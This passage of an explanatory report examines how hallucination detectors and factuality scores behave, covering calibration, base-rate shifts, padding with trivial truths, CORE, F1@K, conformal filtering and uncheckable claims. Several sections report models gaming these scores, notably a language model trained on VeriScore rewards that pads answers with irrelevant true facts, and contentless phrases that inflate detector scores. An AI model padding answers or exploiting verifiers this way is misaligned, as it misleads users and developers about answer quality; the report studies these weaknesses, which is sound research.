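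Training a model to report accurate confidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, which rewards correct answers and subtracts the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, as in the Brier score. They then tested the model on mathematics problems and on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions.

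| Test set | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.8% | too low | 0.075 |
| MinervaMath | 51.8% | 23.0 points too high | 0.231 |
| NQ-Open | 23.3% | 52.4 points too high | 0.524 |

Some of the overconfidence on NQ-Open may come from the change of subject, since the model had trained only on mathematics. But the model was also overconfident on MinervaMath, where its accuracy was 39 points lower than on MATH-500 while its average confidence was less than 10 points lower.

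Wang and colleagues trace this to the model stating only a few confidence values, most of them high. RLCR can reward only the values the model outputs, so the model rarely learns to use low ones. The researchers added a training stage before RLCR, with examples spread evenly over the full confidence range. This lowered ECE to 0.039 on MATH-500 and 0.309 on NQ-Open, where the questions are harder and the model was still badly overconfident.

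### A low ECE without useful information

A model can achieve an excellent ECE by stating nearly the same confidence every time. Wang and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a method called DCPO and tested it on DROP, a set of questions about short passages. It answered 83% correctly and had an ECE of only 0.023, because its confidence clustered around that accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.59, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The extra training stage raised AUROC to 0.76 but also raised ECE to 0.136, so comparing ECE alone would favour the version whose confidence is worse at identifying errors.

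The extreme case is a program that assigns the same confidence to every claim. In the 1,000-claim example, 93.2% of the claims are true, so a constant confidence of 0.932 gives an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a similar trick as "absurd". Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, compare it to a weather forecast that never changes.

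The Brier score is harder to game because, unlike F1, its expected value is best when a model reports the correct probabilities. The constant program has a better ECE than the imaginary detector but a slightly worse Brier score, 0.063 compared with 0.058.

A hallucination detector's ECE may be a poor guide to its other abilities. In *HalluScan*, the best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of 0.527, close to chance. Another method had an AUROC of 0.638 and an ECE of 0.372. Between 39% and 69% of the answers to which it gave a suspicion score between 0.05 and 0.20 were hallucinated. A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In Kim and colleagues' test of references, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a false positive rate of only 5% but an ECE of 0.297.

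Developers do not necessarily have to choose between ranking and calibration. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten methods on six open models. The method with the best ECE, 0.148, had an AUROC of 0.670, almost as high as the best AUROC, 0.672, which a different method achieved. The paper still reports a "persistent trade-off" between the two measures. The test set made more difference. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy hardly rose with confidence for nearly all of the methods.

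### When the base rate changes

A detector that is calibrated at one base rate will be miscalibrated at another, for the same reason that its precision falls when hallucinations are rarer. Suppose that half the claims in a test set are false, and that when a detector gives a claim an 80% chance of being false, it is false 80% of the time. In a text where only 5% of the claims are false, a much smaller share of the claims with that score will be false.

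The usual correction multiplies the odds that a claim is false by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

A score of 80% is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1. Lowering the base rate from 50% to 5% multiplies those odds by 0.0526, giving 0.21 to 1, or a probability of 17%.

Trained detectors may need this correction. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the hallucinated parts of a text, tested a model trained on RAGTruth summaries, most of which contain little hallucinated text. That model predicted similarly low rates whatever the test data, so it tended to find too few hallucinations. Another model, trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the examples contain hallucinations, predicted too many on question sets with low hallucination rates.

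Like the adjustment for average precision, this correction assumes that only the proportions of true and false claims change, so it can fail when the claim mix changes too. Suppose a detector correctly gives easy claims a 1% chance of being false and risky claims a 30% chance. If the share of easy claims falls from 80% to 50%, the base rate rises from 6.8% to 15.5%, but the original scores are still right because each risky claim still has a 30% chance of being false. The correction would raise the score for risky claims to 52%, and ECE would rise from 0 to about 0.12.

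*Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change like this covariate shift. The correction is designed for prior probability shift. The two are likely to occur together, since a newer model may make fewer errors of every kind and also write a different mix of claims. A developer could then correct the scores for easy and risky claims separately, but would need to know the old and new base rates for each kind.

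### Better calibration but fewer catches

Even a real improvement in calibration may not give users a reliable warning of hallucinations. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, October 2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of passages from a search. It uses four small open models, from Phi-3-mini to Qwen2.5-14B, and questions from the HotpotQA and SQuAD question sets.

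For each question, the study compared a faithful answer with one containing an unsupported detail, such as a wrong name or date. It matched the answers by length so that a detector could not use length as a clue. One detector used only perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds the words of an answer. The other combined perplexity with two more measures of token probability and a measure of how much the answer differed in meaning from the retrieved text.

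| Average over eight pairs of model and question set | Perplexity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ECE | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.187 | 0.150 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.867 | 0.862 |
| Median recall at 95% precision or better | 0.366 | 0.297 |

The combined score halved the expected calibration error and improved the Brier score, but it ranked the answers only about as well as perplexity alone. With the threshold set so that at least 95% of flags were right, it caught about 30 of every 100 hallucinated answers, compared with 37 for perplexity alone. The difference is modest and has no confidence interval, so it does not prove that the combined score detects hallucinations less well, but it does show that halving calibration error does not necessarily improve detection.

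A small example shows how this can happen. Two detectors each score 100 answers, half of them hallucinated.

- **Detector A** gives 20 answers an 80% chance of being hallucinated, and all 20 are. It gives the other 80 a 20% chance, and 30 of them are hallucinated.
- **Detector B** gives 50 answers a 70% chance, and 35 of them are hallucinated. It gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 are hallucinated.

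Detector B is perfectly calibrated, while detector A has an ECE of 0.18. B also has the better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.22, and both have an AUROC of 0.70. But A can catch 40% of the hallucinations with no false alarms, while B's precision never exceeds 70% at any threshold. A high-precision alarm depends on the few most suspicious answers, whereas ECE averages over all answers.

A's calibration is also easy to repair. Changing its two scores to 100% and 37.5% would reduce its ECE to 0 without reordering the answers. No similar change to B's scores would help, because they do not separate out a group of answers that are nearly all hallucinated.

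Calibration still matters when a user sets a threshold by weighing the harm of each kind of error, but mainly near that threshold. For a user with the 20% rule, Flores and colleagues' argument implies that the scores are good enough if claims scored above 20% are false more than 20% of the time and claims scored below 20% are false less than 20% of the time. Calibration errors away from the threshold raise ECE without changing any of the user's decisions.

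Ansari and Agrahari's detectors did less well on errors that the researchers had not planted. On 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, mean AUROC was 0.58 for perplexity and 0.64 for the combined score. When the models received only the top search result, perplexity sometimes ranked answers backwards. Its AUROC fell to 0.29 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA and to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, though only 7 of Qwen's 100 answers in that test were supported. The models probably filled gaps in the passage from memory and assigned high probability to those unsupported answers. With a second passage, AUROC rose to about 0.75 for both models. The base-rate correction could not have improved the single-passage AUROC, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

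## How far can trivial claims raise a factuality score?

Easy claims can raise a language model's factuality score as well as the score of the detector that checks its text. Suppose a text makes 10 claims and 5 of them are false, so its factual precision is 50%. If the model adds 40 trivial truths, such as "he was a person" and "he had a career", 45 of the 50 claims are true and the score rises to 90%, even though the text still contains the same 5 errors. With 490 trivial truths instead of 40, the score would be 99%.

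Developers use detectors' verdicts to compare models, train them and filter their answers. A more accurate detector would not stop trivial claims from raising a factuality score from 50% to 90%, since the score can rise this much even when every verdict is correct.

Length alone does not raise a factuality score. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the claims were supported at about 100 words, compared with 90.5% at 500 words. A model can run out of reliable facts as it writes more, but it can always add trivial claims that are true.

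### Padding a biography

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how high uninformative or repetitive text can score. They wrote two sets of sample biographies. The uninformative ones consist of statements such as "Song Kang has a name" and "Song Kang has done something". The repetitive ones state one fact, such as that Adil Rami plays football, about twenty times in different words. The researchers used these samples to guide Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in writing many more. They then trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to respond in one of these styles to an ordinary request for a biography.

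They scored the results with FActScore and SAFE, with and without CORE, their method for selecting which claims count.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
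| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

GPT-2's empty biographies score 28 points higher on FActScore than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

Uninformative text raises scores less where ordinary answers already score well. On geographical subjects, it raised Mistral's FActScore from 79.9% to 86.7%, and on medical questions it raised the SAFE score only from 83.4% to 83.6%.

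Adding sentences like these to an inaccurate biography can also raise its score. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, made each one false with a probability of one half, and had GPT-4o merge the results into a readable text. Then they appended sentences from the tuned models. With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies had a higher FActScore than the originals. With CORE, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals.

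### How CORE selects claims

CORE works between the two usual steps of splitting a text into claims and verifying them. It passes on only some of the claims:

1. A model that judges whether one text follows from another checks each claim against the sentence it came from. At least a set share of the selected claims must follow from their sentences, because the splitting step sometimes distorts the text.
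2. The same model compares every pair of claims. If either claim follows from the other, CORE can select only one of them.
3. Each claim c gets a weight for how informative it is:

   w(c) = −log P(c | generic claims).

For biographies, the nine generic claims include "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". Another model estimates how probable c is given each of them, and CORE uses the highest of the nine probabilities. It then subtracts a small constant, so a claim that adds nothing to the generic ones has a negative weight.
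4. An optimisation program finds the set of claims that has the highest total weight while obeying the rules in steps 1 and 2.

Suppose a text about Adil Rami makes the five claims below, and the last one is false. The probabilities are invented, and the weights omit the small constant.

| Claim | P | Weight | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rami exists | 1 | 0 | No, adds nothing |
| Rami plays football | 0.02 | 3.9 | No, follows from the fourth claim |
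| Rami is a professional footballer | 0.01 | 4.6 | No, follows from the fourth claim |
| Rami is a French professional footballer | 0.0005 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Rami was born in 1995 | 0.01 | 4.6 | Yes |

The text scores 80% without CORE, because four of its five claims are true, and 50% with CORE, which keeps two claims, one of them true.

The weights also prevent a model from earning credit by listing every possibility. Suppose a text claims that a coin landed "heads and tails", and the splitting step produces the claims "heads", "tails" and "heads and tails". One of the two short claims must be true, so counting only those would give a score of 50%. But the combined claim is nearly impossible, so it gets a very large weight. CORE selects it instead of the other two, and the score is 0.

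CORE's main limitation is that it measures how surprising a claim would be about an unknown person, not how likely the model is to get it wrong. "Flaherty is an actor" is improbable for a person picked at random, so CORE can keep it, even though almost any model would get it right. CORE removes generic and repeated claims but can keep many that are specific and still easy.

The test also favoured CORE, because the sample biographies used to train the models contain statements about existing, breathing and having abilities, and so does the list of generic claims. True statements about a related subject, such as how football clubs train their players, would not follow from that list. CORE has an optional relevance check for such cases, but it relies on yet another model. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that their method stops every kind of padding. They had no human labels showing which claims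 should count, and they judged CORE by whether it gave bad text low scores.

Stricter selection can lower the scores of ordinary text too. On medical questions, Mistral's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3% with CORE.

### Does counting supported facts help?

Factual precision also rewards very short answers, since one safe sentence can score 100%. Many researchers therefore report F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted it from SAFE for their own scoring tool, VeriScore. For a text with T claims, of which S have support,

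P = S/T,  R = min(S/K, 1),  F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

R stands in for recall. As *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer should contain, so the formula gives full marks to any text with K supported claims. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared. A text with no supported claims scores 0.

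F1@K does penalise short answers, but padding raises it even more than it raises precision. The next table uses K = 20.

| Text | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Original text | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Original plus 10 specific claims, half of them true | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Original plus 10 trivial truths | 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.75 |
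| Original plus 40 trivial truths | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.95 |

The reason is clearer when the formula is simplified. For a text with no more than K supported claims,

F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

Up to K supported claims, each trivial truth adds 2 to the numerator of F1@K and 1 to the denominator, so it always raises the score. Beyond K, recall stays at 1, but adding trivial truths still raises precision and therefore F1@K.

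Guessing can also raise the score under the same formula. Until a text has K supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected F1@K if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The original text in the table scores 0.33, so adding a guess with a 17% chance of being right would raise its expected score. Its expected precision would rise only if that chance were more than 50%.

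VeriScore tries to exclude padding earlier, by extracting only claims that a search could confirm or refute. SAFE extracted items such as "3.2 is a number", and split one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. But the filter is far from complete. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that VeriScore gave credit for bare song titles, near-copies of the same claim and true statements unrelated to the question.

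They also used a language model to remove the unrelated statements and measured how the scores changed. On 248 requests for information, the precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.618 to 0.491 and its F1@K from 0.615 to 0.500. On biographies, precision fell from 0.351 to 0.283. These drops are upper limits, because two human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals, compared with 99% of the decisions to keep a claim.

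The choice of K makes a similar difference. The same Llama biographies have an F1@K of 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29. Since K is a median over all the models in a comparison, adding a verbose model can lower the scores of the others.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces the fixed number with a list of reference facts drawn from documents retrieved for the question. Recall then measures how well the answer covers those facts. Trivial truths would still raise precision, but they would raise recall only if they were on the list.

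### Training a model on the score

Padding can happen in practice when a model trains on a detector's verdicts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore's verdicts to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and learns to favour those with the highest reward. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details and offered information about immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts on that subject.

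They then compared several rewards. The next table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
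| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding both precision and the number of supported claims gave the highest precision and the most supported claims, but also the worst answers. The researchers looked at the text and found more statements that were general and true but had little to do with the question.

Padding does not explain the whole gain, because the number of unsupported claims also fell by half. The original answers contained 22 unsupported claims each, so a model that only added true claims would have needed about 65 supported claims per answer to reach 74.5%. Some of the fall in unsupported claims may come from dropping risky details, which the averages can't show.

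The relevance term adds a bonus of 0.1 if a language model rates the new answer above the original model's. Compared with rewarding precision alone, it raised the win rate above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

Amatya and colleagues doubt that this bonus is large enough, since the precision term can approach 1. In a training run without the bonus, they asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model replied that it didn't know him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and the soil. This answer had a precision term of 0.93, so losing a bonus of 0.1 would hardly have mattered.

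The results show that the reward rises with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, but not that training made these claims more common. They appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, and in 36% to 46% for all the methods that produced long answers. However, the experiment ran only about a tenth of the original training, and a model that trained for longer could learn to add such claims to increase its reward.

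Excluding irrelevant claims can also change how a method compares with the untrained model. On the requests for information, this training method had slightly higher precision than the untrained model (0.624 against 0.618), but lower precision without the irrelevant claims (0.471 against 0.491). Neither difference is statistically significant.

### Phrases with no content

Every verdict in the padding examples can be right, but some detectors also give a higher score to text that contains no claim. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied detectors that score how well a summary agrees with its source. They looked for pairs of words especially common in high-scoring summaries and from these chose the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence that merely asserts agreement: "The summary entails information in the document."

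Each phrase was tested alone and at the end of real summaries. Four detectors were vulnerable: SummaC-Conv, which uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and three models trained specifically for evaluation, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. On these, a phrase alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. The gains were often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones.

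In one case, which the researchers chose as a striking example, MiniCheck scored the claim that water has a "structural memory" at 0.005. Adding "The document discusses" after the claim raised the score to 0.49. A developer who flagged everything below 0.4 would have caught only the first version.

The phrases hardly changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini when it was prompted to act as a judge. However, its scores are sometimes based on information from its training instead of the source. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, and in 3.1% when the researchers altered the source to contradict well-known facts.

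CORE would probably not help these detectors, because it changes how many claims count, while their problem is in the verdict. A simple test is to append a contentless phrase to each text and check whether the scores change.

### Guarantees that an empty answer can satisfy

A detector can also filter an answer by deleting the claims it trusts least. Conformal filtering, introduced by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, does this with a statistical guarantee. If a user chooses an error level α, then

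P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The threshold for deleting claims comes from a set of answers that people have checked. Suppose one of these answers has four claims. The detector scores two true claims at 0.9 and 0.8, a false one at 0.6 and another true one at 0.3. The lowest threshold that removes the false claim is 0.6. It deletes every claim scored at or below 0.6, so the true claim at 0.3 is lost too.

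With 99 checked answers and a target of 90%, the method sorts the thresholds required for those answers and uses the 90th smallest. If a new answer comes from the same mix as the checked ones, its required threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of being high enough.

The guarantee holds however poor the detector is, but a poor detector has to delete more. If over 10% of the checked answers contain a false claim that the detector rates with very high confidence, the threshold must be very high too, and most of the text in every answer is deleted. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success.

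Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, show how much text a method can delete to meet the guarantee. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often a person needs a shingles vaccine. At the 90% level, the original method deleted almost the whole answer. Across several sets of medical questions, it kept 24% of claims on average, and a better confidence score raised this to 39%.

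Their alternative is to fix how much text to keep and let the guarantee vary. For each question, the method picks a guarantee level that should keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level to the user. For the shingles answer, the level was 63%, and nearly all of the text remained. For most medical questions, it was between 50% and 85%. These levels are well calibrated but much less reassuring than 90%.

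The original guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered answers were wrong substantially more often on subjects the model had probably seen little of in training. Lower error rates on well-known subjects offset this in the average.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose four measures that take account of what is left after filtering:

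- The **non-empty rate** is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- **Non-vacuous empirical factuality** is the share of non-empty answers in which every claim is true.
- **Sufficient correctness** is the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question.
- **Conditional sufficient correctness** is the same share among answers that had enough information before filtering, so it doesn't blame the filter for a bad original answer.

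Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 32 of the other 40 have no errors. The usual measure counts empty answers as factual, so the filter scores 92% and meets a 90% target. The non-empty rate is 40%, and non-vacuous factuality, the share of non-empty answers without errors, is 80%. With 60% of answers empty, a filter could meet the same target with non-vacuous factuality as low as 75%.

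Despite its name, non-vacuous factuality excludes only empty answers. A filter that reduced every biography to "he is an actor" could score 100% on both this measure and the non-empty rate. Keeping 70% of the claims doesn't ensure a useful answer either if the original was padded. The shingles answer ends with advice to consult a healthcare provider, which counts towards the 70% as much as the interval between doses does. Sufficient correctness is the only one of these measures that tests whether the remaining text is useful, and it relies on a language model, GPT-5-nano, to judge that.

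In tests on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, the filters kept few of the true claims at high target levels, whichever detector supplied the confidence scores. The guarantee also failed when its main assumption did not hold. When a threshold set on GPT-4's claims was applied to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics.

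The researchers also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers fell sharply. When they added such claims to the checked answers too, in the same 25% proportion, the share returned to the target, but the threshold rose so far that many more answers were empty.

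## How should claims that cannot be checked be counted?

The scores and filters described so far treat each claim as either supported or unsupported. But a claim can be unsupported because a source contradicts it or because nobody could check it. How a test counts uncheckable claims changes the base rate, and therefore the measured precision of any detector.

### Why a claim may be uncheckable

Some claims cannot be checked even with more searching, because they are opinions or are too vague to be true or false. Song and colleagues give the example of a model comparing betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape.

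Other claims lose their context when a program splits the text. "This is not considered overpopulation" may be clear in the original but can't be checked alone, because nobody can tell what "this" refers to. Lost context can also lead to a wrong verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a sentence in which John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and call the claim false.

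To see how often this matters, they added as much context as possible to each claim, searched for evidence on both the original and expanded versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on how a program extracted the claims.

Finally, a claim can be specific and clear while the source has nothing about it. A better source may then settle the question.

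### How VeriScore and Claimify choose claims

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' scoring tool, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" is a state. Its extraction model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names. The model skips advice, fiction and opinions. In text by GPT-4, VeriScore found 2.08 claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 in creative stories, or about one claim per story.

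Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, has a separate step for ambiguity:

1. **Selection.** A language model discards sentences with nothing to check and trims the others. It discards a prediction that a treatment "could revolutionize transplantation". If a sentence says that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second", it keeps the number and removes "mind blowing".
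2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for phrases with more than one meaning and judges whether readers would agree on one, given the context. "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018" could mean that Taniguchi made the announcement or that he created the project. The context did not settle this, so Claimify discarded the whole sentence, including the date.
3. **Decomposition.** The model splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts any context it adds in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

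Metropolitansky and Larson compared both methods with SAFE and with DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in one step. They used GPT-4o to run all four on answers from Microsoft Copilot.

| Method | Claims extracted | Checkable details missed | Uncheckable details included |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 44% | 3% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 12% | 11% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 13% | 74% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 8% | 80% |

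VeriScore and Claimify are both designed to extract only checkable claims, yet Claimify extracts two-thirds more. VeriScore extracts very little uncheckable content, but it misses nearly half of the checkable content. If the missed details are false more or less often than the extracted ones, the measured hallucination rate will be wrong.

The comparison may favour Claimify because its developers also chose the definition of a checkable claim. GPT-4o labelled which details met that definition, though the researchers reviewed a sample of 80 sentences and agreed with nearly all of its labels.

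### Three hallucination rates from the same verdicts

After a program extracts the claims, researchers have to decide how to count those that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had groups of six AI agents answer 1,317 questions while reading one another's answers. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. An automatic verifier labelled 77,293 of their 85,022 claims as supported, 5,540 as hallucinated and 2,189 as unverifiable.

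The next table applies three counting rules to these claims. It includes a hypothetical detector that flags 80% of the hallucinated claims, 5% of the supported ones and all of the unverifiable ones.

| Unverifiable claims count as | Hallucination rate | Recall | False positive rate | Detector precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 6.5% | 80% | 7.6% | 42% |
| Left out | 6.7% | 80% | 5.0% | 53% |
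| Hallucinated | 9.1% | 86% | 5.0% | 63% |

The detector flags the same claims in every row, but its precision ranges from 42% to 63%. Only 2.6% of the claims are unverifiable, but they make up about a fifth of those it flags.

Mistakes by the verifier could matter as much as the counting rule. Its verdicts disagreed with human judgments on 7.3% of a sample of 1,000 claims, mostly where a claim was ambiguous, combined several facts or had incomplete evidence. Jamshidi also wrongly writes that TruthfulQA produced a larger share of unsupported claims than TriviaQA. The paper's counts give hallucination rates of 6.1% for TruthfulQA and 7.1% for TriviaQA.

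The counting rule matters far more when many claims are unverifiable. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims extracted by GPT-4 against Google results. The annotators found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The share of hallucinated claims is 2.8% if the inconclusive ones count as supported, 4.9% if they are left out, and 45% if they count as hallucinated.

VeriScore uses the last rule, counting both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported" because so few were contradicted. All 320 claims had already passed its test for being checkable in principle. Selecting claims this way can remove opinions, but a search may still find no evidence for the claims that remain.

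### An encyclopedia written from memory

In *LLMpedia* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote an article about the engineer Vannevar Bush without looking anything up, then wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to, and repeated this until it had about a million articles. The researchers split a sample of the articles into claims and had another model compare them with Wikipedia. Subjects more links away from Bush were less likely to have a Wikipedia article, so there was less evidence for checking claims about them.

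The last two columns of the table are calculated for a detector that flags every unsupported claim and no others.

| Links from the first article | Subjects on Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Flagged | Flags known to be false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 33% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 19.7% | 3% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 44.0% | 2% |

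With this detector, the measured hallucination rate would rise from 6% to 44%, although the share of claims known to be false fell from 2% to 1%. Its precision at finding unsupported claims is 100% at every distance, but its precision at finding false claims six links away could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, depending on how many of the unverifiable claims are false.

*LLMpedia* concludes that the model is "not asserting more falsehoods" about obscure subjects, and that the evaluation fails to cover what the model knows. The data cannot establish this, because the true share of false claims six links away could be anywhere between 1% and 44%. A later paper about the project's website, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), is more cautious in places, describing the unverifiable claims as either little-known facts or plausible hallucinations.

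Evidence from other websites can sometimes settle claims that Wikipedia cannot. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported 4 of 10 claims and left 6 unverifiable, and a selection of other websites supported 5 of those 6. But this is a single example, and Min and colleagues' web search found support for only 3 of 30 such claims. For subjects with no Wikipedia article, 41.8% of the claims in *LLMpedia* remained unverifiable even with evidence from other websites.

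The search for evidence used only the subject's name, so a search for the claim itself might have found more. The percentages in the table must leave out subjects with no Wikipedia article, since 56% of claims six links away had support but only 51% of subjects had an article. Including those subjects would make the unverifiable share larger. The figures for one link away come from only ten subjects.

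### Cleaning up the benchmarks

Uncheckable claims also affect which detector appears best. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected statements from 14 fact-checking datasets in which a verifier has to decide whether a document supports a statement. They first showed a language model each statement without its document and removed the statements the model labelled ambiguous or unverifiable, which were about 42% of the total. They removed another 3% that copied their documents so closely that checking them was trivial.

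The proportions varied widely between datasets. In samples of 100 statements, the filter rejected 85 from RAGTruth but only 6 from Reveal, a dataset of reasoning steps, where another 26 were near-copies. These figures overstate how much is uncheckable, because the researchers accepted losing some good statements to be sure that the rest were checkable.

Four language models checked each of the 1,749 statements kept, and other models assessed their reasoning wherever a verdict differed from the dataset's label. This left 344 statements for people to inspect for remaining problems. These reviewers judged 159 ambiguous and 117 mislabelled, together 16% of the 1,749. The models were wrong in the other 68 cases. One ambiguous statement depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, which the document did not mention.

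Seo, Han and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous statements and compared nine other verifiers before and after these changes. The table shows macro-F1 for the five that ranked highest, with their ranks in brackets.

| Verifier | Before | After | Ambiguous statements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
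| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model, fell from second to fifth after the clean-up. It had been slightly ahead of o1, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI, but was now four points behind.

The clean-up may have favoured general-purpose language models. People inspected a label only if at least one of the four models disagreed with it, so errors that all four shared with the dataset went unnoticed. Seo, Han and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but similar models may make similar judgments. This selection also helps explain the very low scores on ambiguous statements, since a statement could enter that group only if a language model had disagreed with its label.

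A verifier's score on ambiguous statements depends largely on how strict it is. When the ambiguity came from missing context, o1 accepted 87% of the statements as supported, but only 60% when its prompt included nine worked examples. The statements have no clear answer, so neither figure is right or wrong, but a benchmark that includes them will reward verifiers that are as strict as its annotators happened to be.

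### When two verifiers disagree

Researchers often lack human labels, so they use an automatic verifier to estimate how many claims are unsupported. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, show how uncertain this estimate can be. They studied Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises Reddit comments, and split its answers into claims. Two verifiers compared 2,000 of these claims with the comments quoted in the answer, other comments listed as sources, and the eight most similar unused comments from the same discussions.

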